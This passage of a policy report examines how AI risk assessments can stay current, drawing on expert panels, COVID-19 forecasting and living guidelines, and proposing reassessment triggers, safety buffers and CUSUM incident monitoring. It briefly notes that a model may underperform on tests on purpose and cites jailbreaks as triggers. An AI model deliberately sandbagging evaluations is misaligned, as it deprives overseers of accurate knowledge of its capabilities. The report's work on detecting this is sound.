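| LEAP | 339 experts and 60 superforecasters at launch | Forecasts, roughly monthly | A new question in the next wave |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts for the 2026 edition | A report each year | Key Updates |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 | A summary report each year | Updates to the General Assembly, up to twice a year |
| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 | Advice to the European Commission's AI Office | An alert at any time |

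The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared on 29 January 2025, 55 days after its writers had finished on 5 December. Meanwhile, OpenAI had announced test results for its o3 model that were well above earlier ones, and Bengio had to add a note about them. The team later decided that the field was moving too quickly for a yearly report and published two shorter Key Updates before the second edition came out on 3 February 2026. The 15 October 2025 update covered capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the 25 November update covered technical safeguards and risk management.

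Without the Key Updates, the average delay between news arriving at a random moment between the two editions and the next publication would have been 185 days. The Key Updates cut it to 100 days. Evenly spaced updates would have cut it to 62, but both came late in the year. The gain was smaller for any one subject. For example, safeguards news from February 2025 wasn't covered until late November, because the October update mainly covered other subjects.

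The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over the objections of the United States. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they must produce a report that is relevant to policy but makes no policy recommendations. The report is timed for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the founding resolution scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, so members had about five months to prepare the first one. An annual report can give governments a shared account of the evidence, but it can't keep up with model releases.

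The EU's scientific panel is the only one of the four with a formal route to enforcement. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then choose to demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model, or designate it as one with systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

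The panel could in principle issue an alert within days of a discovery, without waiting for a scheduled report. In practice, this depends on its members noticing the problem. They have other jobs and no standing access to unreleased models, unlike the METR staff who assess some companies from the inside.

### Expert hours per update

LEAP's published figures allow a rough estimate of the time and money a wave takes. In Wave 2, 277 experts spent about 203 hours in total, at 44 minutes each, and 58 superforecasters spent 87 hours, at 90 minutes each. Together they spent about 290 hours on six questions, or just under 50 hours per question. The true total is probably somewhat higher, because this estimate uses median times. Participation fees for the wave, including $8 for each of 1,022 members of the public, came to about $59,000 before prizes and staff.

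Each expert spends only about nine hours a year, but that adds up to a lot of time for a single update, and much of it may be unnecessary. If panelists' errors were independent, a random 70 of the 277 would give a median with about twice the sampling error, for a quarter of the hours. On a question where experts' estimates range from 9% to 30%, a slightly noisier median is worth accepting to get an answer every three months instead of every year. The institute could survey a different quarter of the panel each time and keep the full group for the most important questions.

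No comparable figures on expert time exist for the panels that write reports. If each of 100 contributors to the International AI Safety Report gave 20 hours, the total would be 2,000 hours, as much as ten LEAP waves, and the core writers would add far more. Unlike a median forecast, a report can explain mechanisms and evaluate studies. Most of that explanation stays valid from one month to the next, but the numbers and the list of current models go out of date much sooner, and a small team could revise them separately.

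### Capture, conflicts of interest and herding

One company would struggle to shift the median answer of a large panel. Of LEAP's 339 experts, 20 were members of its industry group who worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If all 20 gave absurdly low answers, the median would fall only to the 47th percentile of everyone else's answers. Weighting the responses by raking weakens this protection a little. Staff of the top labs then hold 16% of the total weight, and if they all colluded to answer low, the median would fall to about the 40th percentile. Collusion on that scale among rival companies is unlikely, but employees of different labs could lean the same way without coordinating, since they share an interest in AI looking both powerful and safe.

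Some LEAP panelists skip questions on which they have confidential information. This protects their employers and keeps the accuracy prizes fair, but it removes the best-informed answers from the questions where they would help most. The institute could at least publish how many people skipped each question for this reason. Readers could infer from a sudden rise that something was happening inside the labs, although companies might object to publishing the counts too.

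People can influence a panel's report through the choice of members and the wording. A few sentences in a summary can matter more than the views of most members, and wording can't be protected by taking a median, which limits any one member's influence on a numerical estimate. Both the UN and the EU require panel members to declare their interests. The EU also requires independence from AI developers and publishes the declarations, while the UN allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. Strict independence excludes many of the people who understand frontier models best, because they work for the companies that build them or take those companies' funding. Inviting company staff to review drafts, and publishing their comments, would let panels use some of their knowledge without giving them a vote.

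Funders can also shape a panel through the choice of members and questions. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk with close ties to effective altruism, helped pay for LEAP. The institute found that results hardly changed when it gave effective altruists less weight, which is a useful check on the answers. That check doesn't cover the choice of questions, which is harder to audit, although LEAP takes suggestions from panelists and the public.

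Herding is more likely than a deliberate attack. Panelists read one another's published medians, and a member who is unsure may move towards the group because it feels safe. Questions that ask panelists to predict the panel's vote reward this. In the variance formula, herding would lower the disagreement between experts while each expert's own uncertainty stayed the same, which is easy to track because LEAP repeats its questions. Panelists may also ask an AI system for an estimate and submit something close to it. If many of them consult the same few models, 277 answers could contain much less independent judgement than they appear to. A panel can't easily forbid this, but its organisers can put each question to those models and check whether the human answers cluster around the models' answers.

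## What the pandemic showed about rapid expert judgement

LEAP takes about eight weeks to answer a new question, and it may be decades before anyone can check its forecasts of catastrophe. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups of experts gave judgements every week, many of them about numbers that anyone could later look up. Their records show how quickly experts can give judgements, how accurate those judgements were and how long the experts kept giving them.

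### Weekly surveys of disease modellers

In February 2020, before any large computer model of the US epidemic was public, McAndrew and Reich began asking specialists in infectious-disease modelling for weekly forecasts. Their 2022 paper, *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, describes the 13 surveys they ran up to May. Each survey opened on a Monday and closed the next day, and the results went to the public and to state and federal health agencies every week. The researchers approached 72 experts, of whom 41 took part at least once and about 19 answered in a typical week. Each survey had only four to seven questions because every forecast takes an expert a few minutes.

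The researchers combined the answers into a linear pool, which averages the probabilities that the experts give to each possible outcome. If there are E experts and expert e gives outcome x a probability of f_e(x), the pool gives it

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} f_e(x)$$

A linear pool preserves disagreement. If one expert expects 10,000 to 20,000 cases and another expects 40,000 to 50,000, the pool gives half the probability to each range. Averaging their lower and upper bounds instead would give 25,000 to 35,000, which neither expert expected.

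| Quantity | When the answer arrived | How the pool did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported US cases at the end of the week | Within a week | Median 51% too low on average in the first four surveys, and 2.5% off on average in the next nine |
| Reported US deaths by the end of 2020 | Almost eight months later or more | 150,000 to just over 250,000, depending on the survey; the count was 336,802 |
| All US infections, including undetected ones | Never exactly | For early March, 100 to 1,000 times lower than most later estimates |

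The case forecasts improved after 9 March, when the researchers began giving the experts weekly feedback. Feedback may not explain all of the improvement, because growth in US cases slowed in April and the question format changed on 13 April. High and low forecasts can also cancel out in the 2.5% average. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, found that one of the forecasts published at the time was far too low. On 16 and 17 March, the experts' pooled 80% interval for cases on 22 March was 7,061 to 24,180. The count was 33,404, so even the top of the interval was about 28% too low for a date less than a week away.

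McAndrew and Reich nevertheless report that their 90% intervals contained the number of cases in all 13 weeks. Both accounts can be right if the count on 22 March fell outside the 80% interval but inside the 90% one. McAndrew and Reich suspect that a perfect record means the intervals were too wide, but 13 weeks are too few to tell, because well-calibrated 90% intervals would contain all 13 outcomes about a quarter of the time if the outcomes were independent.

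The central forecasts of deaths were too low, but the experts' pooled forecast still gave a useful warning. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, it put the chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year at 66%, and the chance of more than 250,000 at about 45%. A computer model that the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000. For someone planning hospital capacity, the experts' probability of a very bad outcome was more useful than either central estimate.

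The experts did worst at estimating total infections, for which they never had a count to check their estimates against. Their estimates matched those of the computer models of the time, but this agreement was not evidence that either was right, because the experts had probably read the models' estimates and both were far too low for early March.

The experts' pooled forecast ranked in the top half of all forecasts on 36 of 44 scored questions. Giving more weight to experts with better records didn't significantly improve it, because the same people weren't consistently accurate.

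The surveys also included conditional questions, such as how many cases Washington state would report with and without a faster reopening. In the three states covered, forecasts for the scenario closer to what happened were off by 5 to 23%, compared with 54 to 76% for the other scenario. But the researchers had to judge which scenario was closer, and Washington matched neither exactly because it reopened 25 of its 39 counties. As with Metaculus's conditional pairs, nobody could score the predicted effect of reopening.

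### How often the truth fell inside stated ranges

In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 experts and 2,086 members of the public in the UK for four estimates. Around each estimate, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value. If they had judged their uncertainty well, about 75% of the ranges would have contained the true value.

| Quantity | Outcome | Experts' median | Experts whose range contained the outcome | Public |
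| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK deaths by the end of 2020 | 75,346 | 30,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections by the end of 2020 | 6.4 million | 4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 57% | 20% |

The experts were overconfident on every question, though far less so than the public, whose median estimate of UK infections was only 250,000. Members of the public who scored well on a numeracy test did only slightly better than the rest.

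The experts did worst on deaths, the only one of the four outcomes that officials counted directly. So their overconfidence can't be due to the other three outcomes being estimates that depend on a model of how deadly the virus was. The experts were volunteers from social media and nearly half were statisticians, so the government's own advisers might have done better. The survey also asked for a best guess before the range, which tends to keep the range too close to the guess.

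On average, 44% of the experts' ranges contained the outcome. If their errors had followed a normal distribution centred on the truth, doubling the width of every range would have raised this share to about 75%. But most of the forecasts of deaths were too low, so a good correction would also have moved the ranges upwards.

Overconfidence is common in other fields too. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 studies in which professionals gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the true value. In every study, fewer than 90% of the ranges did. Weather forecasters, who get frequent feedback, are unusually well calibrated. Among experts on world politics, those who advised policymakers and spoke to the media most often were more overconfident, so the forecasts that reach governments may be worse than average.

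People with practice at forecasting may need less subject expertise. In early May 2020, the US modellers' median forecast for deaths that year was 256,000, with an 80% interval of 118,000 to 1.2 million. Forecasters on Metaculus gave 197,000, with an interval of 120,000 to 460,000. Both intervals contained the actual number. The Metaculus interval was much narrower, but its median was further off, and one question isn't enough to tell which group was better.

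### Combining computer models

By April 2020, many research groups were publishing their own computer forecasts. The Reich Laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub to collect them. Each week the Hub combined the forecasts into one, called an ensemble, which the CDC used in its public statements.

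Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 79 weeks of forecasts of deaths. Their measure, the weighted interval score, penalises forecasts for being vague as well as for being wrong. Take an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. Its penalty is

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}(u - l) + \text{distance from the outcome to the interval}$$

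The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval. The full score averages these penalties over several intervals, together with the error of the median.

Suppose one team's 90% interval for deaths is 500 to 900 and another's is 300 to 1,100. If 700 people die, the first team's penalty is 20 and the second's is 40. If 1,000 die, the second team's penalty is still 40, but the first team's rises to 120. Like LEAP's scoring rule, this method rewards forecasters for reporting their uncertainty honestly.

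The ensemble's error was 39% lower than that of a baseline that repeated the latest week's deaths. Nine of the other 26 models did no better than the baseline. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time, while those of the three most overconfident models contained it only about a third of the time. The ensemble was the best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half more than 75% of the time. That reliability is valuable to a health agency, which can't know which model will be best next week.

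The ensemble performed worst when the epidemic changed direction. Models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. Averaging cancels errors that differ between models, but if most models extend the current trend, their average will too.

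Cramer and colleagues warn that judging forecasters only by how they did at turning points would reward anyone who constantly predicts dramatic change, since the many weeks in which they were wrong wouldn't count.

Accuracy also fell quickly the further ahead teams forecast. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Only two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their error at that range was 2.9 to 4 times as high as at one week. The largest part of the increase in error came from failing to allow for a new rise in deaths.

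### People against models in Germany and Poland

*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could forecast better than computer models. For 21 weeks from October 2020, researchers and volunteers used a website to forecast cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead. Bosse and colleagues compared the combined human forecast with an ensemble of, on average, five models from other teams.

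Two weeks ahead, the human forecast had 11% less error than the models on cases but 26% more on deaths. People could use news that the models didn't, such as the partial lockdown that Germany announced on 2 November. Deaths depend heavily on earlier cases, and a model can calculate the delay between the two more precisely than a person can guess it. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* notes that a later UK study found the same pattern.

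Neither people nor models foresaw the November peak in German cases. People adjusted fastest once it had passed, and the ensemble adjusted slowest.

The human forecasts were badly overconfident about cases. Their 90% intervals contained the outcome 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% of the time four weeks ahead. How the forecasts were combined may have made this worse. Bosse and colleagues averaged the forecasters' percentiles. When forecasters disagree, this gives a narrower range than a linear pool, as does averaging their lower and upper bounds.

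Few of the 32 participants kept forecasting, and the median number of submissions was one. Only two people took part every week, and both were study authors. Based on the average of 4.7 submissions per participant, those two supplied about 28% of the total. The median question had six forecasters, and some had only two. The website began publishing past forecasts and scores in November, but that wasn't enough to bring people back. The US modellers' surveys had kept 15 to 22 respondents every week, but they ran for only three months at the start of the emergency.

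Combining forecasts also helps less when there are few of them. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covers the first ten weeks of the same project, with 13 teams. The ensemble did well, especially in how often its intervals contained the outcome, but didn't clearly beat the individual models.

### The UK's weekly reproduction number

The effective reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom each infected person infects, given current immunity and behaviour. An epidemic grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Nobody can measure R directly, so modellers infer it from how fast infections are growing and how long one infection takes to lead to the next. In the simplest case, each infection causes the next ones exactly T days later and the number of new infections doubles every D days, which gives

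$$R = 2^{T/D}$$

If T is 5 days, for example, doubling every 3 days implies an R of 3.2, and doubling every 5.5 days implies 1.9.

The Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling, Operational (SPI-M-O), a group of mostly academic modellers, advised the UK government on the epidemic. Manley, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R*, describe how SPI-M-O and the UK Health Security Agency agreed on an estimate for England each week from 2021:

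1. Each modelling team submitted its median estimate of R and four other percentiles.
2. Agency staff combined the estimates, giving every model equal weight.
3. The modellers met to discuss why their estimates differed. They could drop a model that week only if its output contained a clear error or made no epidemiological sense.
4. A review group of officials and academics approved the result and published it as a range, rounded outwards to one decimal place.

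Manley and colleagues rejected the common statistical practice of giving more weight to model estimates with smaller stated errors, because those estimates aren't necessarily more accurate. When they recalculated the estimates for April to December 2021 with other weightings and different numbers of models, the results changed little.

The published range described uncertainty about the models' average, which is not the same as uncertainty about R. Suppose that there are k models, each with a standard error of σ, and that the models differ from one another with a standard deviation of τ. The standard error of their average is

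$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}{k}}$$

With 10 models, σ = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, a 90% interval around an R of 1 runs from 0.94 to 1.06. With 40 models, the interval narrows to 0.97–1.03, even if all 40 rely on the same faulty data. Rounding outwards to one decimal place turns both intervals into 0.9–1.1, a crude but sensible protection against false precision.

The public saw these estimates late. *Fitting the reproduction number from UK coronavirus case data* found that a simple calculation from case counts gave similar values 16 days before the government published its own. Policymakers received the consensus estimates earlier, and part of the 16-day gap arose because the official figure was an average over previous weeks.

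Consensus can also hold back a correct minority view. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* reports that its researchers told the modelling group on 20 March 2020 that confirmed UK cases were doubling about every 3 days. A second team, at Public Health England, had independently reached the same figure. The consensus among the government's scientific advisers was 5 to 6 days, in line with estimates from the best-established modelling groups and leading journals, which were mostly based on Chinese data. Over two weeks, cases grow 25-fold if they double every 3 days, but only 6-fold if they double every 5.5 days. When new local data contradict a consensus based on data from elsewhere, a panel should publish both estimates and state how far apart they are.

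### Living evidence reviews

Doctors needed to know which treatments worked, but the evidence was spread across a rapidly growing number of studies. A systematic review searches for every study on a question and assesses them by a method set in advance. A living systematic review repeats the search continually and adds relevant new evidence.

In *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023) describe their review of infections without symptoms. A program searched a database of COVID-19 papers every week and added 100 to 200 new records. People then had to decide which studies qualified, extract their data and judge their risk of bias. The search in March 2020 produced 89 records to check, and the one in February 2021 produced 4,213. The core team of seven couldn't keep up, so from April 2021 it recruited 20 volunteers, who each agreed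 to give at least three hours a month.

A living review also needs a rule for when to publish. Under the protocol in *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19*, two investigators check new search results every week, and a steering committee decides whether the evidence justifies a new version. Every month, the committee also considers whether weekly searches are still necessary. Other teams set fixed dates for updates or waited for evidence that would change their conclusions. Waiting saves work, but readers who see no update can't tell whether the conclusions still hold or the team has stopped searching.

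Heron and colleagues found 97 COVID-19 reviews that called themselves living, but 63 (65%) had not been updated by November 2022. Some were too new to need an update, but 15 of the 22 from the first half of 2021 hadn't had one either. None of the 97 teams had clearly announced that its review had ended.

Cochrane, an international network known for its systematic reviews, did only somewhat better. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) found that 13 of the network's 25 living reviews had never been updated by June 2023, eight had been updated once, and four more than once. Six review teams had promised updates every four to six months, and only one kept to its schedule.

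The median Cochrane review took 152 days from search to publication, and the median update appeared 410 days after the previous version. Putting these medians into the formula for periodic reports gives an average latency of about 357 days, counting only reviews that were updated. De Silva and colleagues checked 16 treatment and prevention reviews and found that 119 of 241 relevant trials were missing. About 40% of the missing trials had come out while a finished review was waiting for publication.

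The six authors whom De Silva and colleagues interviewed described several causes: they had returned to their normal jobs, funding had ended, and low-quality studies had piled up faster than good ones. Editors also became slower. Of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021, 18 appeared within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later did.

The authors generally believed their conclusions still held, and they may have been right, since a new trial often confirms earlier ones. But only one review let readers see studies that had appeared since publication, through a public spreadsheet, which is far less work than a new version.

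Frequent updates also make false positives more likely. If a treatment has no effect and researchers test the accumulating data at the 5% level five times, at equal intervals, they will find a "significant" effect at least once about 14% of the time. Researchers can correct for this by setting a stricter threshold for each test.

### Living guidelines for doctors

Guideline panels went further than reviewers by turning the evidence into advice. The most sustained effort was Australia's National COVID-19 Clinical Evidence Taskforce, an alliance of health professional organisations. It started on 23 March 2020 and published its first recommendations two weeks later. Turner, Elliott and colleagues (2022) report in *The Australian living guidelines for the clinical care of people with COVID-19* that the taskforce then published an update every week of their five-month study.

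By August 2020 the taskforce had the equivalent of 11 full-time staff, seven guideline panels and more than 200 contributors. Assuming a 38-hour week, each weekly update took over 400 hours of staff time, not counting the time of the clinicians on the panels. In five months the staff screened 4,091 studies and used 189. The panels met 89 times in that period and produced 66 recommendations.

McDonald and Turner (2024), in *Designing, refining and reflecting on 3 years of daily evidence surveillance*, describe how an information specialist checked journals, databases and preprint servers each morning and posted a summary, which the evidence team discussed at 9.30. On 15 July 2020, RECOVERY, a large UK trial, released its hydroxychloroquine results as a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed. The Australian guideline mentioned the results the next day, before any formal change to its advice.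 According to *Care for adults with COVID-19*, the taskforce could publish revised recommendations within days of a major study.

The World Health Organization's living guideline on COVID-19 drugs, which the *BMJ* also published, began more slowly. RECOVERY's investigators announced on 16 June 2020 that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen. WHO recommended steroids for severe cases on 2 September, 78 days later, after researchers had pooled the results of several trials. A pooled result is more reliable than the result of one trial, but WHO could have used a note like Australia's to tell doctors about the new evidence in the meantime.

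Working quickly meant relying on unfinished research. Of the 129 studies included in the Australian guideline in its first year, 61 had appeared as preprints. The team therefore set up alerts for retractions and corrections, and removed several studies of hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin as concerns about their methods emerged.

The taskforce could work at this pace because it limited its scope. It left out vaccines, testing and public health measures, and relied mainly on randomised trials, which are easy to find in databases. For some other topics it used living reviews from groups it trusted. It also started with experienced staff from Cochrane Australia. Whenever the methods had to change, the evidence team wrote a short document explaining the change (White, Turner and colleagues, 2024, *Living methods for living guidelines*).

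The work was still exhausting. Five months in, some staff were working until midnight, and others, on loan for three to six months, had to return to their usual employers. The taskforce nevertheless maintained the guideline for more than three years and openly retired it in August 2023.

### What doesn't carry over to AI

The biggest difference between forecasting COVID-19 and forecasting AI catastrophe is feedback. Pandemic forecasters learned within days how many people had tested positive, and Cramer and colleagues could score each model on up to 17,006 combinations of place, week and forecast horizon. McAndrew and Reich thought their 48 questions with known answers were too few to support strong conclusions about accuracy. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had only 38 resolved questions after three years, across all subjects.

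Forecasts of AI catastrophe resemble the pandemic estimates of undetected infections more than the weekly case forecasts. Experts estimating undetected infections had no outcome to learn from and read the same models. Their estimates agreed with those models but were wrong by a factor of 100 or more. Close agreement among an AI panel's estimates of catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that they are accurate.

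Experts predicted too narrow a range of outcomes for both COVID-19 and the 2014 Ebola outbreak. They underestimated COVID-19, but Recchia and colleagues note that the Ebola outbreak was less severe than experts had predicted. The pandemic therefore doesn't justify simply raising every estimate of AI risk.

Disease modellers could also estimate deaths from infections, because some share of infected people die after a delay that researchers can estimate. This is why models forecast deaths better than people did. Nobody has a comparable formula for turning a benchmark score into expected harm, so averaging several AI risk models can't be expected to work as well as the Forecast Hub did.

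The pandemic record also does not show how well rapid expert judgement resists manipulation. Forecasters mostly worked from the same public counts, which were incomplete but outside any forecaster's control, whereas AI companies control much of the evidence about their own models.

Policy responses complicate forecasting for both pandemics and AI. A forecaster may give a low probability of disaster because they expect the government to prevent it. If officials take that forecast as a reason to do nothing, that assumption no longer holds. Bosse and colleagues therefore distinguish forecasts from projections, which describe what would happen if nothing changed the trend. An AI panel should ask for both, for example by repeating a question on the condition that no new safeguards or laws take effect.

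### What an AI panel could copy

Panels work faster if organisers prepare them in advance. McAndrew and Reich recommend training a pool of expert forecasters before the next emergency, and the Australian taskforce could publish within two weeks because much of its team already existed. Organisers should also recruit more people than each round needs. The US surveys got about 19 answers a week from 41 contributors, so an organiser who wants 20 answers at short notice needs roughly 45 willing members, and more if the panel will run for longer than three months.

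Questions should keep the same form from round to round, with only the dates and model names changing. McAndrew and Reich changed their answer formats several times, which made it harder to tell whether the experts had improved. Some AI questions could give a panel regular feedback. Gray Swan's jailbreak competitions take place about every six weeks, so the panel could predict the highest success rate in the next one and learn the answer soon afterwards. But good scores on these questions wouldn't show that the panel's forecasts of catastrophe are reliable.

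An equally weighted linear pool is a sensible default for combining answers. It needs no track record, and it keeps a worried minority visible in the result. Organisers could widen the panel's ranges on short-term questions once they had enough scores to calculate by how much. They can't calculate a correction for questions about catastrophe, so they should publish the individual estimates alongside the pooled result.

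Staffing is harder to copy, because the pandemic's urgency drew in volunteers who left as that urgency faded. AI risk has no obvious end date, so a programme that depends on volunteers will probably fall out of date, as most living reviews did. A small paid team could do the daily searching, with experts serving fixed terms of a few months. AI systems can now do much of the screening that wore out the review teams, which should make such a programme cheaper than the Australian one, though people would still have to check what the systems discard.

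Every living assessment also needs a rule for when to end it. The *BMJ* gives a living review two years, after which its editors and authors decide whether to continue. Two years is far too long for a judgement about frontier models, but an AI assessment could likewise carry a date on which it loses the label "current" unless a named person has checked the new evidence and renewed it. If nobody has time to do that, readers will at least know that the assessment is out of date.

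## Triggers for reassessment, and how much to redo

The Australian COVID-19 taskforce kept up with new evidence by searching for it every morning. Few AI assessors have the resources to do this. Triggers take less work, because assessors revisit a judgement only when an event they chose in advance puts it in doubt.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Murray, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an expert workshop whose participants couldn't agree on how often to update risk models. But they generally agreed that important new evidence should prompt an update and that a fixed schedule alone isn't enough. A fixed schedule is too slow when the field moves quickly, and it wastes effort when little has changed.

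### Seven kinds of trigger

| Basis of the trigger | Example | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | 90 days since the last coverage date | Anything that happens between dates |
| Training compute | A training run above a set number of calculations | Gains from better training methods, or from more computing power during use |
| Test scores | A time horizon above 20 hours | Abilities that no test covers |
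| A new deployment or tool | The model gains access to the web | Changes made by outsiders, such as a new agent program built around the model |
| An incident | A reported AI-enabled theft of over $1 million | Harm that nobody reports or traces to AI |
| A broken safeguard | A jailbreak that works on most harmful requests | Jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves |
| A forecast | A probability of a major attack above 10% | Events that forecasters overlook, or a forecast that someone has manipulated |

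Training compute gives the earliest warning, because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, explains that some developers skip detailed assessments for models below a compute threshold, except for specialised models such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. But a compute threshold can't catch gains after training, such as Mythos Preview's improvement in AISI's tests when it was given more computing power.

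Test scores measure a model's capabilities more directly. Some developers track measures that take little compute throughout training, such as how well the model predicts scientific text, and investigate if the results depart from the pattern of earlier models. The Frontier Model Forum recommends investigating unexpectedly low scores as well as high ones, since the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

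A deployment trigger works only if the deployer knows that the system has changed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications run on a model that another company maintains and can update without notice. A hospital with a rule to reassess such an application after every change could miss these updates, so it would need a contract that requires the supplier to announce them.

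Incidents are the most convincing evidence of danger, but they come too late to prevent the first harm. They can also be hard to attribute to AI. Jackson and colleagues note that public trackers of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI played a part.

An elapsed-time trigger is a good backstop because it is the only one that works even if nobody has noticed anything. It also suits risks that grow slowly after a release. Users keep finding better prompts and tools for a model, so months after launch they may be able to elicit a dangerous ability that testers couldn't. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum suggests treating test results as valid for a limited time.

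A team with several triggers doesn't need to run a full assessment for each one. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can compare a new model with earlier ones on automated benchmarks within days. Testing for a specific dangerous skill takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Simulating most of an attack with human volunteers is too expensive to repeat for every model. A simple trigger can therefore start a quick check, and the team needs to test further only if the result is worrying.

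### Safety buffers

An alarm set at the level of ability that would be dangerous goes off too late, because models keep improving while the assessors work. A safety buffer is the gap between the alarm and the level of concern. If capability doubles every d days and a reassessment takes L days, a capability of x at the alarm grows to x × 2^(L/d) by the time the reassessment is finished. To keep that below the level of concern, c, the alarm must satisfy

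$$x \le c \times 2^{-L/d}$$

METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. The twice-yearly report in the earlier example has an average latency of L = 120 days, so the alarm must be set at about 47% of the level of concern. If a time horizon of 100 hours would be dangerous, the reassessment has to start when the time horizon reaches 47 hours.

A faster reassessment needs a much smaller buffer. At the same rate of progress, the alarm could be set at 92% for a reassessment that takes two weeks. A company that also needs 60 days to strengthen its safeguards should include those days in L, which lowers the alarm to 32%. Gaps between tests also lower the alarm, since capability may pass it the day after a test. With monthly tests and L = 120, the alarm should be set at 39%.

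The buffer is only as reliable as the estimate of d. If a company had used METR's older doubling time of seven months, it would have set its alarm at 68%. At the current pace, models would reach the level of concern from there in about 62 days, when the reassessment would be barely half finished.

The formula also assumes that capability grows steadily, but it jumps with each new model. If the newest model is at 46% of the level of concern, just below the alarm, and its successor is 1.5 times as capable, the successor starts at 69%. The level of concern is then about two months away instead of four. Testing saved versions of a model during training would reveal the jump earlier.

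On some tests, scores jump too far from one model to the next for a buffer to help. The success rate on AISI's Zero Energy network went from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, so an alarm at 47% would have given no warning. Partial scores, such as the number of steps a model completes on AISI's easier network, The Last Ones, help because they can show progress well before the first full success.

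### Detecting a rise in noisy numbers

Monthly incident counts vary by chance, so assessors who respond to every bad month will waste a lot of time. If they wait for a terrible month, they may overlook a lasting rise. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, addresses both problems by adding up the evidence over time. Factories use it to detect small faults in production.

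Let X_n be the number of incidents in month n and μ₀ the normal monthly average. The running total, C, starts at zero and changes each month:

$$C_n = \max\left(0,\; C_{n-1} + (X_n - \mu_0) - k\right)$$

The alarm goes off when the total, C, exceeds a chosen level, h. The allowance, k, stops ordinary variation from building up in the total. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, sets k at half the size of the rise the user wants to detect. C never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't offset a later rise.

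Suppose incidents normally average 2 a month, the assessors want to detect a rise to 4, and h is 3. Then k is 1, and the total grows only in months with more than 3 incidents. If the counts are 2, 1 and 3, the total stays at zero. If the next four counts are 5, 4, 3 and 5, the total is 2, 3, 3 and then 5, and the alarm goes off in the last of those months, when the total first exceeds h.

At 4 incidents a month, the total grows by an average of 1 a month, so it typically takes about four months to exceed the alarm level of 3. If incidents occur independently, the exact average is 4.2 months. The table compares this alarm level with a lower one and with the simpler rule of reacting to any month with at least six incidents.

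| Rule | Average delay after a rise from 2 to 4 | Average time between false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CUSUM with h = 1 | 2.4 months | 16 months |
| CUSUM with h = 3 | 4.2 months | 85 months |
| Any month with six or more incidents | 4.7 months | 60 months |

With h = 3, CUSUM slightly beats the simple rule on both measures. Lowering h to 1 nearly halves the delay but produces about five times as many false alarms. At that setting, tracking one kind of incident produces a false alarm every 85 months, so a team that tracks 20 independent kinds would get one about every four months.

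Control chart settings from manufacturing don't suit AI incident monitoring. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, uses an alarm level of 5 standard deviations, which gives an average of 465 observations between false alarms, or almost 39 years with one observation a month. But at that level, a lasting rise of one standard deviation takes about ten months to detect, by which time METR's time horizons would have grown nearly sevenfold.

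Even four months is slow by that standard. Counting near misses, such as attacks that a safeguard blocked, would give faster results because there are more of them. If near misses rise from 20 a month to 40, the first month's count will usually show the increase. Assessors should also track incidents per user. If the number of users doubles, incidents may double without the system becoming less safe for each user, although the total harm still doubles.

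An ordinary CUSUM on capability scores would always end in an alarm, because those scores keep rising. Assessors can instead add up the differences between each new score and its forecast. An alarm then means that progress is consistently faster than expected, and that any buffer based on the old doubling time is too small.

### Forecasts made in advance of a trigger

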